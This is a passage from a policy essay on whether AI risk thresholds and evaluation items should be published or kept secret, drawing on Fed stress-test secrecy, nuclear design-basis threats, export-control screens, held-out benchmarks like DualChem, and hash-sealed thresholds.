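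The police can also hide better than a benchmark's owner can hide the questions, because a developer that runs its own model during the test sees them.

Most importantly, the drivers in this example know the speed limit whether or not the police announce their locations. The speed limit corresponds to the threshold value, and the police locations to the choice of skills and test items. Lazear's argument can justify surprise inspections, but it does not support keeping the threshold value secret.

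### The Federal Reserve's secret models

US bank regulators have argued about the same choice for years. In an annual "stress test", the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that each bank must hold a buffer equal to the projected fall in its capital ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends. If the Fed projects a fall from 12% to 9% and the dividends equal 0.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5% of those assets.

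Banks knew this formula and the Fed's recession scenario, but not the full models the Fed used to estimate losses in that scenario. Before 2019 the Fed described the models only broadly. It then released more about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but still withheld some details.

In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended keeping the Fed's stress-test models secret. "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system," he said. If the models underestimated losses on one kind of loan, a bank that had read them could make more of those loans and appear safer than it was. Banks replied that even with their best preparations, they could fail the tests unexpectedly and at great cost.

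Leitner and Williams (2020) model both problems mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only its model's imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but the regulator wants the bank to hold it only if it would keep enough of its value in a crisis.

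For example, suppose a bank gains $30 million if it holds a risky asset and passes the test, and loses $70 million if it fails. If the regulator's estimate is secret, holding the asset is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is at least 70%. The bank might have one of three assets:

| Risky asset | Does the regulator want the bank to hold it? | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easier test |
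|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | No | 20% | 40% |
| Fair | Yes | 60% | 75% |
| Good | Yes | 90% | 95% |

Under a hard, secret test, the bank will hold only the good asset, even though the regulator also wants banks to hold fair ones. This is the excessive caution that banks complain about. If the regulator makes the test easier but keeps its estimates secret, the bank will also hold the fair asset and still avoid the bad one. If the regulator reveals its estimates, the bank will hold anything it knows will pass. With the easier test, that includes the bad asset 40% of the time.

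In Leitner and Williams' model, secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, because the regulator can correct excessive caution by making the test easier. Sometimes partial disclosure is better still. The regulator could tell the bank only whether its estimate is above or below some cut-off, so that a bank with a low estimate knows to be careful.

But full disclosure is better if banks differ enough from each other and all face the same pass mark. This exception could easily apply to AI. A government threshold would probably be the same for every developer, and a delay that OpenAI could absorb might bankrupt a company of 20 people. The small company might hold back a harmless model because it couldn't risk a bad result, while OpenAI went ahead with a more dangerous one.

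As in Lazear's example, the bank in Leitner and Williams' model always knows the pass mark. Hiding the pass mark would work less well than hiding the estimate. When the estimate is secret, a bank with a good asset can expect to pass and a bank with a bad one can expect to fail, so the fear of failing mainly discourages banks from holding bad assets. If the regulator instead revealed the estimate and hid the pass mark, a good asset and a bad one with the same estimate would have the same chance of passing, and the fear of failing would discourage banks equally from holding either.

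The same should be true of AI models. If the test items are secret, a developer that knows its model is harmless can be fairly confident about the result. But if developers have the items and only the threshold value is secret, the developer of a harmless model that scores 16% is as unsure of the result as the developer of a well-disguised dangerous model with the same score. This argument assumes that developers know more about their models than the test can show, which won't be true of a new ability that nobody has noticed.

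### What the Fed decided

The Fed has now chosen disclosure. In late 2025 it published comprehensive documentation of its models and proposed to publish it every year, with public comment on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1 to finalise the reforms on 30 September 2026. The final rules largely match the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half.

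The Fed argues that disclosing its stress test models will help banks plan their capital and so lend more to households and businesses. Disclosure may also improve the models. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* argues that confidentiality prevents independent checks of their accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate, secret models could lead banks to put their money in the wrong places. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes the Fed governor Stephen Miran as saying that the test had never faced the scrutiny that public comment would provide.

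Michael Barr, another governor, dissented. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that disclosure would lead to over-optimistic results, partly because banks would game the models and partly because the Fed would make less conservative modelling choices. The Fed's choices could become less conservative even if every bank were honest, because affected companies that can comment on each assumption have a strong incentive to challenge only the ones that cost them money.

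It's too early to tell who is right, because banks have had the full documentation for only about a year. The evidence that secrecy makes banks too cautious is indirect. Leitner and Williams cite research suggesting that uncertainty about mortgage rules caused banks to lend less, but those weren't stress-test rules. In Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, bank groups say the secrecy made credit scarcer and more expensive, but they were suing the Fed at the time.

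The banking debate provides a good reason to hide AI test items when developers could exploit them, although developers may then hold back harmless models. It doesn't support hiding the threshold value, because the banks' pass mark was never secret.

### A number more exact than the science

Developers who explain why they avoid numbers mostly cite uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the biology thresholds of six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as they stood in May 2025. All six used words instead of numbers, such as "material uplift" (Amazon), "significantly assist" (Anthropic) and "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (OpenAI).

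Some of these thresholds compare the model with what was available in a fixed year. OpenAI compared a novice using its model with one using the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023. Amazon instead used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. The Forum notes that a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost", in which each new model seems to add little because the alternatives have also improved. With the year fixed, readers knew what OpenAI would compare its model with, but not how much better the novice had to do.

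The Frontier Model Forum says that developers must judge for themselves how much uplift is "significant", and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed the threshold. In its general paper on thresholds, the Forum adds that risk is hard to estimate reliably because AI may fail in unprecedented ways and its interactions with society are hard to model.

These are valid reasons not to have a number, or not to let one number decide everything, but they don't justify hiding a number the company uses. If a company privately uses 17.5%, it could tell readers about the uncertainty by publishing "17.5%, but anything from 12% to 25% would be defensible." Some journalists would quote only the 17.5%, but the more serious danger is that the company's own staff treat a model at 17.4% as safe, which secrecy wouldn't prevent.

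Thresholds defined in words also have drawbacks. The Forum acknowledges that companies' safety standards may be hard to compare because "significant" is subjective, and suggests that developers agree on what it means. It also warns that without thresholds set in advance, safety decisions may become more ad hoc. An unpublished number could still help with this inside a company, because a manager who wanted to release a model would have to argue against a figure already on file. But outsiders couldn't tell whether someone had changed the figure just before the release.

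### Lawsuits and competitors

Companies may also prefer not to publish numbers because a broken numeric promise is easier to prove in court. This is an inference from their incentives, and neither of the Forum's papers mentions legal liability or competition as a reason to avoid numbers.

The inference is plausible, but publishing a number can also protect a company. A developer that promised to review models scoring at least 17.5%, and then released one that scored 14% on a properly run test, has good evidence that it kept its promise, whereas one that promised to review models with "severe" risks could spend months arguing about what "severe" meant. Fear of being held to a promise is a poor reason to hide it from the people it is supposed to protect. California's grounds for redacting a framework include trade secrets but not this fear.

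Commercial disadvantage is a better reason to withhold some results. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that publishing its perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands, and a score for an unreleased model could reveal even more. The threshold value usually reveals much less, because it reflects what the company considers dangerous rather than what it has built.

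A company with a strict threshold might lose business to a competitor without one. But this would come from having the threshold, not from publishing it, since a secret threshold of 17.5% delays the company's models as often as a public one. If the threshold is public, competitors can adopt the same limit, and customers or regulators can ask competitors that haven't adopted it why not.

### Slow to change

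A published number may be harder to revise, and the Fed's bank stress test is a recent example. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 while it collected public feedback on its overhaul of the test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. He had opposed public comment on the models because he thought it would make the tests stagnate, and he said this was now happening, with buffers frozen at outdated levels.

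A delay like that would be worse for AI, because models are improving so quickly that a threshold could be badly out of date before officials finished consulting on the next value.

But the Fed's delay came from consulting the public, not from publishing. A developer could announce a new threshold on its website the day it adopted it. A government agency may be legally required to consult first. The banks that sued the Fed claimed it had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules. An agency worried about a similar lawsuit could ask Congress for the power to lower a published threshold immediately and consult afterwards, while still having to consult before raising one.

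Making the number somewhat hard to change is also useful, because outsiders have little reason to rely on a threshold that a company can quietly raise just before a launch.

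## Partial disclosure: public screens, held-out tests and later release

The owner of a threshold can publish its value even when the test items must stay secret. If the value itself must stay secret, the owner can still let someone check it. These approaches differ in what the public sees, who can check the rest, and what can go wrong.

### A public screen before a classified test

A government can publish a simple rule for deciding which models to review and keep the review secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposes this for the framework under Executive Order 14409. Officials would keep their classified hacking tests. A public screen, based on computing power or capability and updated over time, would let developers know whether to expect a review, ideally before they finish training a model.

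Her precedent is US export control. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, so that companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed classified. An encryption key is a string of bits that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 64-bit key takes 256 times as long to guess as a 56-bit one. An exporter can compare its product's key length with the published limit without knowing how the government's codebreakers work.

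Key length is an unusually convenient measure, though, because an engineer chooses it and can read it off the design. Nobody has to run a test or argue about how the test was set up. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of training operations, which has the weaknesses of any computing threshold, and De Mooy adds that developers can arrange their training to stay under the limit. A capability screen would avoid much of this, but her example, automated hacking ability, is a broad category, so officials would still have to pick a benchmark and a value.

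Anyone with access to a model can check whether it crosses the threshold on a public benchmark. Only cleared officials can check the classified test, so De Mooy wants limits on how they use it. If officials didn't finish their review by a deadline, the developer could release the model. Officials would have to explain their decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. The public would get annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

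The arrangement fails if a dangerous model scores below the public screen's threshold, because it then never takes the classified test. Suppose the screen catches 80% of dangerous models and the classified test catches 90% of those that reach it. Together they catch 72%, and even a perfect classified test would raise that only to 80%. If officials lower the screen's threshold until it catches 98%, the two together catch about 88%. A lower threshold also sends more harmless models to the classified test, but officials can still set it low because the only consequence for those models is a second test.

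Developers can also easily aim for a score just below a public screen, much as Nvidia designed its A800 chip to stay below US export limits. Officials could discourage this by testing a random sample of the models that score below the screen. If they tested one in four, they would have about a 22% chance of catching a dangerous model just under it. In a voluntary system, developers would have to agree to the sampling.

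### A public value on hidden questions

An owner mainly worried about contamination can hide only the questions and publish the threshold value, the test conditions and every model's score. DualChem, the 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the US government, has secret questions but no published threshold value. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that policy decisions are up to the government.

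The government could easily set a threshold on DualChem. Models generally got about half of its questions right, and the best got about two-thirds, so a threshold of 60% would send the best models to review but not a typical one. The standard error at that score is about 2 points, so chance would rarely put either kind of model on the wrong side. It would be harder to show that a score of 60% has something to do with making a chemical weapon.

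The government would also have to specify how it counts refusals. In Scale's tests, models answered most questions even when they recognised that someone could misuse the information. They were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk as high and the benefit as low. A later model might refuse more often. If it refused a fifth of the questions and got 60% of the others right, it would score 48% if refusals counted as wrong and 60% if they were left out.

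Like DualChem, a new evaluation platform from NIST, the US standards agency, will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

If the scores and the threshold are both public, anyone can check whether the owner treats similar models alike, but outsiders still can't check the questions. Experts curated DualChem's questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, but expert review can miss faults, as it did when engineers reviewed SWE-bench Verified.

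Releasing some of the questions later would help. Suppose the owner publishes 100 of the 600 each year, chosen at random from those that wouldn't help somebody build a weapon. Outsiders can look for faults in the released questions and estimate how many the hidden ones contain. The owner can also check for contamination. If a new model scores 75% on the 100 released questions and 60% on the 500 hidden ones, the gap is about three standard errors, so the model has probably seen the released questions. The standard error on the hidden questions would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2 points in the first year, but after three years it would be 2.8, and the owner would need to write new questions.

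### A public rule with protected details

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also publishes a general description of a threat but keeps the numbers secret. Nuclear power plants must be able to defend themselves against an attack called the design basis threat. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers willing to kill or be killed, who have help from an insider and carry explosives and silenced automatic weapons. They may come in several groups, by land or water, and combine the assault with a vehicle bomb. The text also covers cyberattacks, but it doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb.

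According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the specifics, such as weapons and ammunition, are in separate documents that only people with clearance and a need to know can read. The commission can change these documents without making a new rule if the changes stay within the scope of the public text. This lets it respond quickly to new intelligence, but the less specific the public text is, the less it limits the commission. In 2007 the commission changed the wording on weapons from "up to and including" to "including", to give itself flexibility in what it assumes attackers might carry.

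People could criticize the rule even though its public text gave no numbers. The commission received 919 comments on the 2007 rule. Several commenters complained that plants wouldn't have to defend against 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The commission disagreed, citing a government report that described those attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, but it didn't reveal its own number. Readers can also see that the current text doesn't list an attack from the air, although one petition had asked for shields around reactors to protect them from aircraft.

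Every three years, a mock attack force from outside a plant tries to get into its vital area and damage or destroy it while the commission monitors the exercise, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* dates these exercises to 1991. The exercises can show that a plant isn't ready for the secret threat, but not that the commission has made that threat too weak.

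In 2006 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into that possibility. It found that the number of attackers generally matched what the commission's threat experts had first recommended. But the experts had changed some other recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to certain weapons. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO concluded that the process made it look as if the commission had asked what the industry could reasonably defend against rather than what terrorists might do. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* recommends that a different office collect the industry's views so that the threat experts can work without that pressure. The same advice would suit the White House, which took AI companies' changes to its draft framework.

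An owner can also keep the same threat but weaken what plants must do about it. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new security rules to "enhance efficiency" (*modernizing security requirements*, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plants could replace their armed guards with local police, and that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. This is the view of a critic who has long campaigned for stronger security at nuclear plants. He could make his case on the day the proposal came out because the plants' duties were never secret.

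An AI version of this arrangement might state publicly that it covers any model that "lets a criminal gang without elite hackers take over a large company's network", and keep the tasks and the threshold value in a protected annex. Developers would learn far more from that description than from the executive order's "advanced cyber capabilities". The case for hiding the number is weaker than it is for nuclear plants, however, because a hacker can do little with a threshold value, while a terrorist who knew how many attackers a plant's guards had trained to stop would bring more.

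### Auditors, legislators and judges

GAO's nuclear work shows how a trusted outsider can examine a secret number on the public's behalf. GAO compared the number of attackers with the experts' advice and published its criticism without disclosing the number. Hickok points out that the executive order gives GAO no role in checking AI thresholds.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a different kind of outside assessor. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under its proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't rely on money from AI developers because their agreements restrict outside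 work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, the standards agency, would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the government, since they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a badly designed test, but less so to expose an official who had moved the threshold to help a favoured company.

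Congress is considering bills that would broaden oversight, but none is aimed at the NSA's threshold, according to the descriptions by De Mooy and the law firm Crowell & Moring. De Mooy cites the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. She also cites the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees of reports of serious incidents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. It also mentions state laws, including a safety-audit law in Illinois and new California laws on validating AI auditors. Incident reports would reach Congress only after something had gone wrong, and an audit would cover a threshold value only if the auditor had a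 right to see it.

Some audits should start sooner under the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. The White House announced these dates after a meeting with the companies on 3 December, according to CNA (2026):

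- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Neither the December statement nor Crowell & Moring's summary of the Accord mentions threshold values, so the auditors are not guaranteed to see any. They assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly. If one of the controls is "review any model that scores at least X", an auditor can hardly check it without knowing X, so some auditors will probably see a company's own unpublished numbers. But the companies hire the auditors, and a company that prefers vague controls may have no number to show. The NSA's classified value would be even harder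 for auditors to see, because they would need the government's permission.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on common thresholds. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

A judge can also read a secret value in private. The executive order creates no enforceable rights, so for now the most likely way to bring the value before a judge is a lawsuit over a request for records. De Mooy wants officials to be required to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report on their reviews. If they kept failing, the programme would expire or need a new vote under De Mooy's proposal.

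All these outsiders need permission to publish their conclusions. Publishing that "the threshold is higher than the agency's own experts recommended" would barely help an adversary, but it would alert the public to a possible problem.

### A sealed value

With a sealed value, the public can check for itself, though only afterwards. The owner publishes a cryptographic hash of the threshold before the test and reveals the threshold once the test is over. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which for the widely used function SHA-256 is 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the text. The procedure goes like this:

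1. The owner writes down the threshold, for example "17.5%", and adds a long random string.
2. It hashes the whole text and publishes the hash somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper.
3. Testers run the model.
4. The owner publishes the threshold and the random string. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash.

Without the random string, the seal would not hide the threshold. A percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, from 0.0% to 100.0%, so an outsider could hash them all in well under a second and see which one matched. A random string of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all with a single threshold would take more than ten trillion years, even at a billion billion guesses a second. The owner needs a new string for every threshold, because once it reveals a string, outsiders can find any other threshold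 sealed with that string by trying 1,001 values.

The seal also has to stop the owner from changing the threshold later. To claim that the same hash stood for 25%, the owner would need two texts with the same hash, and finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take around 2^128 attempts with the best general method. But if the owner simply joins the number to the string, "17.5" followed by "23ab" is the same text as "17.52" followed by "3ab", so the owner could claim either threshold. Labelling each part and putting a separator between them prevents this.

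The sealed text should also include the benchmark version, the test conditions, the decision rule and the consequence. Otherwise the owner could keep the 17.5% threshold but switch to a weaker harness.

Even a perfect seal shows only that the owner had written down a particular threshold by a particular date. It leaves several ways to mislead people:

- **Testing first.** The owner might have tested the model privately and then sealed a value just above its score. Sealing the value before training ends makes this harder.
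- **Sealing several values.** An owner could publish separate hashes for 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, then open whichever one suited it. It should publish one numbered hash per model and state in advance which model it covers.
- **Never opening it.** The owner could claim to have lost the string. It can reduce this risk by leaving a copy with a third party and agreeing that failure to open the seal counts as crossing the threshold.
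- **Ignoring it.** The hash can't show that the score is accurate, that the owner acted on the result, or that 17.5% was a sensible threshold to begin with.

Like any secret threshold, a sealed one is most useful against gaming when a government tests companies' models. Once the seal is opened after testing, the companies could also verify that officials hadn't moved the threshold to catch one of them. The threshold would then be public, so officials who didn't want developers to know it in advance would need a new one for the next round.

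If the government refused to declassify the value, it could reveal the sealed value privately to a judge or a congressional committee, who would compare it with the public hash. The owner of a held-out test could use the same method for its questions. Before the first test, it would hash each question together with its own random string and publish the hashes. When it later released a batch of questions, outsiders could confirm that they were the originals.

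### Matching the arrangement to the reason

| Main reason for secrecy | Most suitable arrangement | What the public can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks would show attackers what officials can detect | Public screen, then a classified test | Which models face review | A dangerous model below the screen never reaches the classified test |
| The tasks would leak into training data | Public value on held-out items | Whether the owner applies the value consistently | Faulty questions stay hidden until their release |
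| The numbers would expose gaps in defences | Public rule with protected details | The kinds of threat covered and the required response | Industry can weaken the details out of sight |
| The results or methods are commercially sensitive | Disclosure to auditors | The auditor's conclusions, if the auditor may publish them | The company chooses the auditor |
| Developers would aim just below the value | Sealed value, opened after the test | Whether the owner changed the value after sealing it | The owner may have known the result before sealing |
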